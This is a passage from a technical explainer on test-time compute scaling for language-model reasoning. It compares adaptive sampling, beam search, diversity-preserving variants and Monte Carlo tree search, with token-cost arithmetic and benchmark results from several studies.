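With α = 0.95, a problem on which 80% of traces fall below the target needs 14 traces, and one on which 97% do needs 99. The program estimates this fraction, F, from the scores so far, assuming they follow a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1. One version also uses a small model that predicts the curve from the problem's text. These results are for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

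| Method | MATH500 | Tokens | AIME 2024 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 94.8% | 22,135 | 70.0% | 79,367 |
| Best of 64 | 94.0% | 174,693 | 80.0% | 637,293 |
| OptScale, cap 64 | 94.6% | 110,001 | 83.3% | 503,002 |
| OptScale with predictor, cap 64 | 94.6% | 76,284 | 80.0% | 343,491 |

On AIME 2024, the predictor version matched best of 64 with 46% fewer tokens. On MATH500 it saved 56%, but best of 8 was slightly more accurate with less than a third of the predictor version's tokens, so a lower cap would have been a better way to save tokens there. The formula is also based on scores, so it shares best of N's tendency to favor wrong traces that score well.

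### Giving hard problems more traces

Stopping early on easy problems frees tokens for hard ones. Charlie Snell and colleagues made the best-known case for this in 2024, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 on MATH. They sorted problems by estimated difficulty and chose the best strategy for each level. This matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 16 traces instead of 64. However, they estimated difficulty by scoring a very large number of traces per problem, and did not count that computation. On the hardest problems, extra computation of any kind helped little.

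*Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (Zuo and Zhu, 2026) avoids a separate difficulty estimate by treating the whole benchmark as a bandit problem. The program draws one trace for every open problem, closes any problem whose trace scores above a threshold, and repeats until the shared budget runs out. The early traces serve as both attempts at an answer and a measure of difficulty.

A problem with success rate p takes about 1/p traces to solve. An even split must give every problem as many traces as the hardest one needs, while the adaptive program needs roughly the sum of 1/p over all the problems. For a hundred problems with success rates of 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, the adaptive program needs about 500 traces and the even split about 10,000, ignoring logarithmic factors. A program that starts by drawing 16 traces for every problem to gauge its difficulty wastes most of the 16 on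 each problem it would have solved in two.

This calculation assumes a perfect checker. With the answer key as the checker, Llama-3.1-8B covered 11.1 points more of MATH500 than it did with an even split at an average of 8 traces per problem, and the even split needed about 31 traces to match that coverage. With a process reward model choosing the answers, accuracy was 1.4 points higher than with an even split at an average of 16 traces, and the even split needed 32 traces to match it.

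The difference comes from how the traces were allocated. Zuo and Zhu gave Llama-3.2-1B an average of 32 traces per problem and split MATH500 into easy problems, which it could solve within 32 traces, and hard problems, which it couldn't. With the answer key, easy problems received an average of 6.5 traces and hard problems 85. With the reward model, the averages were 23 and 51, because it often failed to recognise a correct solution, so the problem kept receiving traces.

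For reasoning models, Zuo and Zhu replaced the scorer with agreement among traces, and stopped sampling a problem once more than half of its traces gave the same answer. With Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, this gained 3.3 points, or one problem, at an average of 8 traces per problem. They estimate that an even split would need four times as many traces to match it. They measure most budgets in traces rather than tokens, which favors a method that moves traces to hard problems, where traces tend to be longer. The adaptive method still did better in a check on programming problems with equal tokens.

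A model can't solve some problems however many traces it generates, and a program that keeps every unsolved problem open will use up its budget on them. On the MATH500 problems that Llama-3.2-1B had failed in 16 attempts, the basic method did no better than the baselines. Zuo and Zhu got better results by favouring problems whose traces gave more varied answers. Problems beyond the model's ability tended to produce incomplete or badly formatted answers, which counted as little variety, so the program moved on to problems where at least some traces reached a usable answer.

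## Beam search: keeping the best partial solutions

Beam search builds several solutions in parallel. After every step, it keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions and uses the tokens saved by dropping the others to try several ways of continuing the ones it keeps. Threshold pruning usually lets a trace run for a while before checking whether to drop it.

### One round

Beam search samples a batch of first steps, each usually ending at a blank line. A process reward model (PRM) scores them, and the search keeps the best w, where w is the beam width. It then samples b continuations of each one, where b is the branching factor. The PRM scores all w × b candidates, and the search again keeps the best w, repeating this until the solutions are complete. It picks the final answer by score or by a score-weighted vote.

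In the soda problem with w = 2 and b = 2, the program might have kept two partial solutions, both correct. One has computed that three people drank 9 sodas, and the other that two people drank 8.

| Kept partial solution | Sampled continuation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Three people drank 9 | Two people drank 8, making 17 | **0.93** |
| Three people drank 9 | The other three drank 12, making 21 | 0.35 |
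| Two people drank 8 | Three people drank 9, making 17 | **0.91** |
| Two people drank 8 | One person drank 5, making 13 | 0.88 |

The program keeps the two candidates that reach 17 and correctly drops the one with the misreading. But both remaining candidates are at the same point, so the next round will do much of its work twice.

### The token cost

For a solution with D steps, beam search with width w and branching factor b generates about w × b × D candidate steps. If w and b are both 4 and the solution has ten steps of 60 tokens, the search generates 160 candidate steps, or 9,600 tokens. A single trace would take 600 tokens, so the search uses as many tokens as 16 complete traces, and a vote over 16 traces is the natural baseline.

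The PRM also has to process every candidate. If it reprocessed each partial solution from the start, it would process 52,800 tokens in this example, not counting the problem statement. With a cache of earlier results, it processes only the 9,600 new tokens.

Every candidate also has to wait until the PRM has rated the whole batch. Jeong, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving*, measured this delay for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The median share of running time spent waiting was about 20 to 55%, and larger on harder problems.

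### How much accuracy the tokens buy

Beam search looks very efficient in some comparisons. In 2024, Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* compared it with best-of-N on MATH500, using Llama 3.2 1B. Beam search with four candidates per round matched best-of-N with 16 complete traces, and 16 candidates per round matched 256 traces. The 16-fold difference in the second case is large partly because best-of-N accuracy was barely improving by 256 traces.

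In *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) counted the generated tokens. They used a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for GSM8K and a fine-tuned Mistral-7B for MATH500. The voting methods and best-of-N each used ten traces, while beam search kept five partial solutions and generated five continuations of each.

| Method | GSM8K | Tokens | MATH500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trace | 65.7% | 80 | 30.2% | 250 |
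| Majority vote | 75.3% | 830 | 34.0% | 2,440 |
| Best-of-N | 81.9% | 830 | 35.2% | 2,440 |
| Score-weighted vote | 81.7% | 830 | 37.2% | 2,440 |
| Beam search | 82.8% | 1,550 | 37.8% | 6,500 |

The token formula gives 25 × 250 = 6,250 tokens for beam search on MATH500, close to the 6,500 measured. Beam search used 2.7 times as many tokens as best-of-N and scored 2.6 points higher. It scored only 0.6 points (three problems) higher than a weighted vote, which uses the same scorer without search. A weighted vote over 26 traces would have used about as many tokens as beam search, but the comparison does not include one.

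The gain from continuing a good partial solution can be much larger on a single problem. On a hard AIME 2025 question, Yang and colleagues paused 64 traces midway and drew 64 continuations of the one their scorer rated highest. Of these, 87.5% were correct, compared with 6.2% of independent traces, and the method used about half as many tokens. They chose this problem as an illustration and warn that committing to a single partial solution can also produce confident wrong answers.

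### Keeping the partial solutions different

Hugging Face found that beam search did worse than best-of-N on easier problems, especially at large budgets, and sometimes worse than a majority vote. When one step received a very high score, all the surviving solutions soon descended from it, so the final vote was among near-copies.

Diverse Verifier Tree Search (DVTS), Hugging Face's remedy, splits the search into separate subtrees. Each subtree keeps only its own best candidate, so high-scoring candidates in one subtree cannot displace those in the others. With 16 candidates per round and a branching factor of 4, there are four subtrees, and the solutions returned have at least four different openings. DVTS did better than ordinary beam search at large budgets and worse at small ones.

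REBASE, introduced by *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024), replaces the cut-off with a sliding scale. It gives every partial solution a share of the next round's continuations according to its score. Hooper, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ETS*, write the number for partial solution i as

Wᵢ = N × exp(Rᵢ/T) / Σₖ exp(Rₖ/T), rounded up

where N is the number of continuations per round, R is the PRM's score and T sets how strongly the scores matter. Suppose N = 16, T = 0.2 and four partial solutions score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. REBASE gives them 9, 6, 2 and 1 continuations. (Rounding up brings the total to 18, so a strict budget needs some trimming.) Beam search with a width of 2 would give them 8, 8, 0 and 0.

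REBASE's accuracy also levels off as the number of continuations grows. In Hooper and colleagues' tests on MATH500, a 34-billion-parameter Llemma model scored 47.2% with 16 continuations per round, 50.8% with 64 and 52.0% with 256. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model went from 38.8% to 43.4% and then down to 42.4%. More varied solutions also slow the search in a way that token counts don't measure. REBASE, DVTS and beam search used similar numbers of operations at the same size, but REBASE took much longer to run because its solutions share less text and so need more memory. Hooper and colleagues' own method drops partial solutions that mean the same thing as others, which cut this memory by a factor of 1.8 and raised throughput by a factor of 1.4 with no loss of accuracy on MATH500.

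Wang and colleagues also merge duplicate steps, such as "3 + 4 = 7" and "4 + 3 = 7". A small model turns each step into a vector, and the program groups steps with similar vectors. The standard version of this model often ignored differences between numbers, so they trained it further on about 100,000 pairs of steps. They tested merging with best-first search, which always extends the highest-rated partial solution anywhere in the tree. Merging cut its token use from 2,470 to 880 per GSM8K problem, while accuracy rose from 82.4% to 83.6%. Merging saved much less with beam search, which went from 1,550 to 1,170 tokens on GSM8K and saved almost nothing on MATH500, because beam search extends a fixed number of partial solutions whether or not they are worth extending.

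Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, build variety into the selection rule itself. Their program chooses the set of partial solutions with the highest value of

sum of scores − B × √(sum of similarities over all ordered pairs in the set)

where each solution also pairs with itself, similarity runs from 0 to 1, and B sets the size of the penalty. The reasoning is that a PRM which overrates one solution will probably overrate others like it. In the soda example, treat the two candidates at 17 as identical and the one at 13 as unrelated to them. With B = 0.1, the identical pair is worth 1.84 − 0.1 × √4 = 1.64, while the pair scoring 0.93 and 0.88 is worth 1.81 − 0.1 × √2 = 1.67. The program now keeps one solution at 17 and one at 13. Joo and Klabjan report average improvements of 17 to 35% over ordinary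 PRM-guided search, and the best result in 14 of 16 settings.

### Why the best wrong candidate gets an inflated score

As with best-of-N, a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong candidate that scores well by chance. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on the useful pool size for beam search.

One model of a beam search round has n candidates, exactly one of which is correct. The correct candidate's true quality is higher than the others' by Δ. Each candidate's score is its true quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ.

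The correct candidate gets one draw of noise, which is zero on average. The wrong ones get n − 1 draws, and the one that threatens the correct candidate is the luckiest. The chance that a single draw exceeds z standard deviations is roughly e^(−z²/2), so among m draws about m × e^(−z²/2) will do so. This number falls to one when z = √(2 ln m). The best wrong candidate therefore scores about

true quality of a wrong candidate + σ√(2 ln(n − 1))

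With 7 wrong candidates the bonus is about 2σ, and with 90 it is about 3σ. The correct candidate stays ahead on average only while Δ is larger than this bonus. Solving for n gives the largest useful pool:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

Dalal and colleagues set the branching factor equal to the width, so a width of k gives k² candidates and the largest useful width is the square root of n̂, rounded down.

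| Δ/σ | Largest useful pool | Largest useful width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 3 | 1 |
| 2 | about 8 | 2 |
| 3 | about 91 | 9 |

The limit grows exponentially with the square of Δ/σ, so a modestly better scorer allows a much wider search. Dalal and colleagues advise improving the scorer before widening the beam.

The limit is conservative, as they acknowledge. Beam search keeps several candidates, so it loses the correct one only if enough wrong ones outscore it, and a real pool often holds more than one correct step. The simple formula for the bonus is also too high for small pools. For seven wrong candidates it gives 2σ, while their more exact version gives about 1.4σ.

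Even past the limit, picking the top-scoring candidate does no worse than picking at random, as long as correct steps score higher on average and the noise is the same for all candidates. With Δ/σ = 2 and 16 candidates, twice the limit, the correct candidate still gets the top score about 59% of the time under the same assumptions, while a random pick would be correct 6% of the time. The formula gives the point at which the best wrong candidate starts to outscore the correct one on average. For search to be less accurate than no search, something else must go wrong, such as the scorer tending to rate wrong steps higher.

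### Two scorers on 5,975 questions

Dalal and colleagues tested the idea on MR-Ben, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects including mathematics, medicine and logic. They ran the same beam search with two scorers. The first was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the generating model, so the search keeps the candidates that model was most likely to write. The second was Math-Shepherd, a PRM with 7 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy at widths 1 to 4, where a width of 1 means no selection.

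| Model and scorer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity | 59.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| Mistral-7B, perplexity | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PRM | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PRM | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B, PRM | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% |

At width 4, ranking partial solutions by perplexity did not improve Qwen's accuracy and lowered that of the other two models by 5.4 and 3.9 points. Ranking them with the PRM raised accuracy by 3.4 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Llama and 8.9 for Mistral. With the PRM, a width of 2 used about a quarter of the tokens of a width of 4 and gave Llama 4.2 of its 6.2 points and Mistral 8.5 of its 8.9.

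The losses with perplexity are less certain than the gains with the PRM, since the standard error for Llama at width 4 was 3.4 points. If the losses are real, wrong steps were probably often more fluent than right ones. In one biology question, the search dropped the correct answer for a wrong one whose score was better by 0.009. In 44.3% of the 2,770 selections in that subject, the scores of the top two candidates were within 0.1 of each other. Dalal and colleagues suggest looking for such narrow margins in a small trial run, or checking whether a width of 2 beats a width of 1, before using a larger width.

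These results fit the formula but don't test it closely. Nobody measured Δ or σ, so the limits that Dalal and colleagues give for the two scorers (a width of 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the PRM) come from the accuracy figures they are meant to explain. Widening the PRM search until accuracy falls would be the decisive test. Dalal and colleagues stopped at width 4, where one subject with one random seed took about a week on a single graphics processor. They also didn't compare beam search with a vote over 16 complete traces, which would use about as many tokens as width 4.

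*Inference Scaling Laws* and Hooper and colleagues used far more than 16 candidates per round with REBASE, but their searches spread the continuations more widely than beam search does. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) comes closer to testing beam search with larger pools. It keeps four partial solutions and raises the branching factor from 4 to 12 on MATH500, which gives pools of 16 to 48 candidates. Its new scorer's lead over the others was largest in the larger pools, and reached 4.9% over a scorer trained only on final answers. This is consistent with Dalal and colleagues' conclusion that scorer quality matters more as the pool grows.

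### Redrawing a step until it passes

LATTS, by Uscidda and colleagues, extends one partial solution at a time instead of picking the highest-scoring candidate from a pool. The model proposes a step, the PRM gives it a score r between 0 and 1, and the program accepts the step with probability r. If the program rejects the step, the model proposes another, up to 32 times. A stricter version accepts only steps that score above a threshold such as 0.99.

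The program makes more tries on harder steps. If the average score of proposed steps is s, it needs 1/s tries on average, which is 1.25 for an easy step with s = 0.8 and 10 for a hard step with s = 0.1. For a solution with eight of these easy steps and two of the hard ones, it draws about 30 candidate steps. The beam search in the earlier example draws 160, because it draws sixteen for every step regardless of difficulty.

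Redrawing also limits the damage from wrong steps that score well by luck. Suppose 20% of proposed steps are correct, and the program accepts 90% of those and 5% of the wrong ones. Then 82% of accepted steps are correct, however many tries it takes to get one. In beam search, the risk of keeping a wrong step with a lucky score grows with the size of the pool. LATTS can still go wrong if the PRM consistently gives a certain mistake high scores.

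With the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH500 and 100,000 tokens per problem, LATTS was about 15% more accurate than beam search. The strict threshold worked best for a single solution, but the looser rule worked better when the program took a weighted vote over many solutions, probably because it allowed more variety. On 90 AIME problems, the strict threshold was best at every budget. When no proposed step passes, the program can redo the previous one, which gave better accuracy per token than restarting the solution.

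### The best method depends on the model, the scorer and the problem

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, compared best-of-N, beam search and DVTS on MATH500 and AIME 2024, using generators of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and seven PRMs. They sorted problems by how often a single trace from the same generator solved them, and found that the best method varied across problems.

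| Generator size (parameters) | Easy (over 50%) | Medium (10–50%) | Hard (under 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7 billion | Best-of-N | Beam search | Beam search |
| 7 to 32 billion | DVTS | DVTS | Beam search |
| 72 billion | Best-of-N | Best-of-N | Best-of-N |

Their explanation is that small models need a scorer to correct their course at each step, while large ones usually don't.

The PRM that scored partial solutions mattered as much as the model that generated them. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, searches guided by PRMs from the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math families improved steadily with larger budgets. With Math-Shepherd or the RLHFlow PRMs, search sometimes did worse than a majority vote, and best-of-N with the same PRM usually did better than search. PRMs often score text inaccurately when it comes from a model unlike the one that generated their training data. These errors affect best-of-N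 only in the final selection, but they can affect beam search at every step.

PRMs also changed how many tokens the search used. Two RLHFlow scorers share a base model but were trained on different solutions, which averaged 237 tokens for one and 333 for the other. With the same generator and nominal budget, search with the second scorer used nearly twice as many tokens. *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (2026) reports that solutions from PRM-guided search on GSM8K were 80% longer than those from its own method, which scores chunks of text with a larger language model's probabilities. Two searches with the same width and branching factor can therefore use quite different numbers of tokens.

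Liu and colleagues' best configurations raised Llama-3.2-1B from 26.0% to 66.2% on MATH500, where a majority vote reached 39.0%. With 512 candidates it reached 72.2%, just above the 71.4% that Llama-3.1-405B scored with a single trace. On AIME 2024, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 10.0% and the 405-billion one 23.3%. A 3-billion-parameter model beat the 405-billion one on both benchmarks, but its search took only about 28% fewer operations (3.07 × 10¹⁷ against 4.25 × 10¹⁷). Liu and colleagues also report compute reductions of a hundredfold or more, but these come mostly from the small model's lower pretraining compute.

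Larger generators gained less from search. Qwen2.5-0.5B rose from 31.6% to 76.4%, and Qwen2.5-72B from 83.8% to 91.8%. This is partly because the large model had little room to improve, and its eight-point gain still removed about half of its errors. Search also did not make up for a lack of reasoning training. Qwen2.5-7B guided by a 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 91.0% on MATH500 and 36.7% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.4% and 63.3% with one trace.

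### A discarded partial solution is gone

In the soda problem, the program had kept two partial solutions that reached 17 sodas. Each gets two continuations. One subtracts 17 from 36 and answers 19, leaving out the 5 sodas that one person drank, and the other adds the 5 to make 22. Suppose the PRM scores the two wrong continuations 0.95 and 0.94, and the two correct ones 0.90 and 0.89. All four scores are high and close together, but the program keeps only the top two, which both answer 19. No correct solution remains, so the final vote is unanimous for the wrong answer. If the program had sampled complete traces instead, the ones that ended in the correct answer, 14, would still be in the pool.

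Joo and Klabjan show that if each round has some minimum chance of losing every workable partial solution, the risk compounds over the length of the solution. If a search has a 98% chance of keeping a workable one in each round, it has about an 82% chance of still having one after ten rounds and about a 36% chance after fifty. Joo and Klabjan also assume that scores are least reliable early on, as DeepConf's were, so the earliest cuts are the most dangerous.

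A wider beam helps because more wrong candidates must outscore the correct one before the program drops it. Under Dalal and colleagues' assumptions, with Δ/σ = 2 and one correct candidate among 16 in every round, the chances are as follows.

| Kept out of 16 | Correct one survives a round | Survives ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | under 1% |
| 4 | 89% | about 30% |
| 8 | 97% | about 75% |

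All three searches use the same number of tokens, so keeping eight partial solutions leaves only two continuations for each. This is a drawback, although the table seems to favour keeping as many as possible. If half of the continuations of a correct partial solution are also correct, two continuations will both be wrong a quarter of the time, while four will all be wrong about 6% of the time. With a fixed number of tokens, keeping more partial solutions makes the search less likely to discard a correct step but more likely never to generate one.

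## Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps every partial solution it generates, along with a running average of the scores of attempts that passed through it. A branch that scores badly at first gets fewer tokens, but the program can return to it later, whereas beam search can't go back to a partial solution after dropping it. The method comes from game playing. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced its best-known selection rule in 2006, and DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero combined the method with neural networks to reach superhuman strength at Go.

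### The four stages

The program repeats a round of four stages until its budget runs out. Each node of the tree is a partial solution, and each child adds one step to it. Suppose solutions have ten steps of 60 tokens, and the program has reached a partial solution with three steps written.

| Stage | What happens | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Select | The program walks down from the problem statement, choosing one child at each level, until it reaches a partial solution that it has not yet extended | 0 |
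| Expand | The model writes four possible next steps | 240 |
| Evaluate | The model continues one of the four to a final answer (a "rollout"), and a scorer rates the result | 360 |
| Pass the score back up | The program updates the average score and the visit count of every partial solution on the path | 0 |

This round takes 600 tokens, as many as one complete trace, plus the tokens the scorer reads. Beam search used 9,600 tokens in the earlier example with the same step length, enough for 16 such rounds. Skipping the rollout and rating the new steps directly would allow 40 rounds with the same tokens, but the search would then depend on ratings of unfinished solutions.

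Some rollouts use far more tokens. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a common variant in which the model writes several candidates for every step of the rollout and continues from the best-rated one. With four candidates per step, the round above would take 1,680 tokens, and 9,600 tokens would cover only five full rounds. The variant offsets some of the extra tokens by keeping the steps from each rollout in the tree, so later rounds can start from them.

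When the search ends, the program can return the finished solution with the best score. AlphaZero-style programs instead run a number of rounds, choose the next step largely by how often the search visited it, and then search again from there.

### Choosing where to go next

During selection, the program has to balance branches that have done well against branches it has hardly tried. The standard rule is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". It chooses the child with the highest value of

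Q + c × √(ln N / n)

where Q is the child's average score, n is the number of visits to the child, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the child collects visits and grows slowly while its siblings collect them.

Suppose the program has visited a parent 10 times, and c = 1.

| Child | Average score | Visits | Bonus | Total |
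|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | √(2.303/6) = 0.62 | 1.22 |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | √(2.303/3) = 0.88 | **1.38** |

The program chooses B, although A has the better average, because three visits are weak evidence that B is worse. If B's average stays at 0.5, the program will choose it once more and then go back to A. With c below about 0.39, the program would have chosen A instead.

AlphaZero's rule, PUCT, also multiplies the bonus by the probability the model gives the step. One common form is c × P × √N / (1 + n), where P is that probability. If the model gives A a probability of 70% and B 30%, the totals are 0.92 for A and 0.74 for B, so the program stays with A.

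### How language differs from a board game

A program can list every legal move in a Go position, since there are at most 361, but it can't list every possible next step of a solution, because each call to the model may return a new one. Most MCTS programs for language sample a fixed number of continuations at each node and never add more. If 10% of the model's next steps are right, all four samples at a node will be wrong 66% of the time. Later visits can't fix this because they only go to existing children. Two of the four samples may also be the same idea in different words.

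Rollouts also take much more computation in mathematics than in games. A game program can run thousands of them for one move, whereas Kim and colleagues used 12 to 32 per mathematics problem. With 12 rounds and four possible first steps, each first step gets about three visits. If completions from one of them succeed half the time, the average of three right-or-wrong results has a standard error of 0.29, much larger than the 0.1 gap between A and B in the example.

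Finally, a program can determine with certainty who won a finished game, but not whether a finished solution is right. Some programs score solutions with a PRM and others by agreement among the answers. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives +1 to each finished solution with the currently most common answer and −1 to the rest, then recomputes the averages throughout the tree. This steers the search towards the majority answer whether or not it is right, so it fails on the same problems as a majority vote. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a 2026 survey, lists node score design among the most critical problems in the field.

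### Twenty-three test sets

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) reports the broadest comparison on mathematics, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and a PRM of the same size on 23 problem sets, from school arithmetic to AIME 2025. Best-of-8 returned the trace whose last step had the highest PRM score. Beam search kept four partial solutions and sampled six continuations of each. MCTS sampled eight continuations per node, ran rollouts to a final answer, and averaged only the scores of finished solutions. The mean rank in the table is a method's average place among all the methods on each set, so lower is better.

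| Method | Mean accuracy | Mean rank | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 3.13 | 82 |
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 4.43 | 82 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 5.74 | 56 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 5.09 | 187 |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 4.00 | 210 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 3.26 | 894 |
| Coverage of the 8 traces | 79.8% | – | 82 |

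In a paired test across the 23 sets, neither beam search nor MCTS differed significantly from best-of-8. Beam search generated 2.6 times as many tokens as best-of-8, and MCTS generated 11 times as many.

One multiple-choice set, MMLU-STEM, pulls down MCTS's average. MCTS scored 31.7% on it and best-of-8 scored 74.0%, and the cause isn't clear. On the other 22 sets, MCTS averaged 73.0% and best-of-8 72.6%. On the hardest problems, the 60 from AIME 2024 and 2025, MCTS solved 15 and best-of-8 solved 9. At least one of the eight traces was correct on only 13, so MCTS solved at least two problems that all eight traces missed. But MCTS used as many tokens as about 87 traces, which would also have included correct answers to more problems, and nobody tested MCTS against that many traces.

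Cinquin and colleagues blame the PRM. Coverage was seven points higher than best-of-8 accuracy, so the model often wrote a correct solution that the PRM did not rank highest. Some of that gap probably comes from lucky guesses, since it was largest on multiple-choice sets such as AQuA, where coverage was 94.1% and best-of-8 scored 76.0%. The correlation between the PRM's score and whether the final answer was right is better evidence. It was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was also higher on problems from GSM8K and MATH, which the PRM was trained on, than on the other sets.

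Even a perfect scorer would show some of this decline, because a model can write a good opening and then make a mistake. The greedy search results are stronger evidence that the ratings are flawed. Greedy search keeps only the best-rated next step, so it should work well if the ratings reflect the chance of eventual success. But raising the number of candidates from 6 to 20 more than tripled the tokens used and didn't improve accuracy.

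Cinquin and colleagues also designed a method that keeps drawing candidates until the expected improvement in the best rating falls below a set threshold. It scored 70.5% or 71.4%, depending on how they set the threshold, both significantly worse than best-of-8. Finding steps with higher ratings didn't help because the ratings weren't good enough. MCTS was less affected because it used only ratings of finished solutions, but it had to generate those solutions first.

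The study covers one generator and one PRM. Cinquin and colleagues expect similar results from other PRMs with the same flaws but leave open what a better scorer would do.

### Letting the tree decide how wide to grow

*Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) introduces adaptive branching MCTS (AB-MCTS), which removes the fixed number of continuations per node. At every node, the option of writing a new child competes with the existing children. The program keeps a probability distribution over the score each option might lead to, draws one random score from each distribution, and follows the option with the highest draw. An option with little evidence behind it has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes high enough to get it a visit.

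Each node in AB-MCTS is a complete answer, and its children are revisions of it, so the program can score a node as soon as the model has written it, without a rollout. Misaki and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on programming contests and machine-learning engineering, where it beat both repeated sampling and ordinary MCTS at the same computational budget. On such tasks, unlike in contest mathematics, the program can run a candidate solution against tests and show the model what failed.

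Miyamoto and colleagues later ran AB-MCTS on mathematics, with the same limit on output tokens for every method. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B on the hardest problems of MATH500, averaged over three trials. Repeated sampling here is best-of-N, since it returned the trace the scorer rated highest.

| Method | 10,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 39.3% | 43.8% | 45.0% |
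| Ordinary MCTS, one step per node | 33.3% | 40.6% | 43.0% |
| AB-MCTS, one answer per node | 31.1% | 32.3% | 34.3% |
| AB-MCTS, one step per node | 12.4% | 17.9% | 20.9% |

The version of AB-MCTS that branched after every step did worse than a single greedy trace, which scored 22.4%. It probably used most of its budget opening new branches and finished few answers. The version with complete answers still scored far below repeated sampling. Revising an answer seems to help little when the model gets no new information about what was wrong. In the same experiment, repeatedly refining one solution scored only 24.1% at 30,000 tokens.

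Ordinary MCTS did better. It was 6.0 points behind repeated sampling at 10,000 tokens and 2.0 points behind at 30,000. On AIME it was ahead at 20,000 and 30,000 tokens, but only by a few problems. Miyamoto and colleagues' variant, Budget-Guided MCTS, shifts from opening branches to finishing them as the budget runs down. It averaged 43.4% over the three budgets, against 42.7% for repeated sampling.

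### Dividing the visits more evenly

Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, found that AlphaZero-style search can get worse as its budget grows. They generated solutions with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, fine-tuned on each benchmark's training problems. They replaced rollouts with a value network trained to predict whether a partial solution would end correctly. In trees that ended in wrong answers, the search had visited a few steps repeatedly. Because the program favours the most-visited step when it commits, it passed over alternatives it had barely tried.

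ReSCALE uses sequential halving to choose among the possible next steps. With 8 candidates and 24 rounds of search, for example, it gives each candidate one round and drops the worse half. It then gives the remaining four candidates two rounds each and drops half again. The last two get four rounds each, and the winner becomes the next step. No candidate can take most of the rounds early, and later comparisons use more evidence about each candidate.

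ReSCALE also changes how the 8 candidates are picked from the steps the model has sampled. It adds Gumbel noise to each step's log probability and keeps the 8 steps with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing steps according to their probabilities without replacement.

| Method | GSM8K, 500–2,000 tokens | 6,000–8,000 tokens | 16,000–18,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero-style search | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
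| ReSCALE | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% |

The two searches used similar numbers of tokens in each column, so the comparison is close to matched. From the middle column to the last, ReSCALE gained half a point for more than twice the tokens, and that gain is smaller than the spread between settings. ReSCALE mostly kept accuracy from falling. In a separate test, it scored 60.1%. Replacing sequential halving with PUCT lowered this score by 4.7 points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7 points.

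Best-of-32 with the same value network scored 53.4% with 3,500 tokens. The smallest trees scored higher with fewer tokens, which is some of the better evidence for tree search on mathematics. However, the comparison did not include majority voting, which would not have used the value network. With a weak scorer, choosing from 32 traces can also give worse results than choosing from fewer, as the earlier best-of-N results showed.

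On the Game of 24, best-of-32 scored 54.1% with 2,500 tokens, while ReSCALE and the AlphaZero-style search both scored over 80% with 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. One bad early combination of numbers can make 24 unreachable, so a search that abandons such a start saves the tokens needed to finish the trace. ReSCALE reached 85.3% with 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, compared with 82.9% for the AlphaZero-style search.

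### Counting ideas instead of wordings

UCT's bonus depends on how often the search has visited each child, which can be misleading when two children express the same idea in different words. Zhang and colleagues give an example from a real search tree. Branches A and B make the same substitution and reach the same quadratic equation, but word it differently, while branch C uses a different identity. The search had visited A eight times, and B and C once each. UCT gave B and C the same bonus, although the search had already explored B's idea through A.

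Zhang and colleagues prove that if every inferior idea comes in m equivalent wordings, UCT loses about m times as much to exploration when it counts each wording separately as when the wordings share a count. The theorem applies in the limit of very many rounds, but their searches stopped after at most 128.

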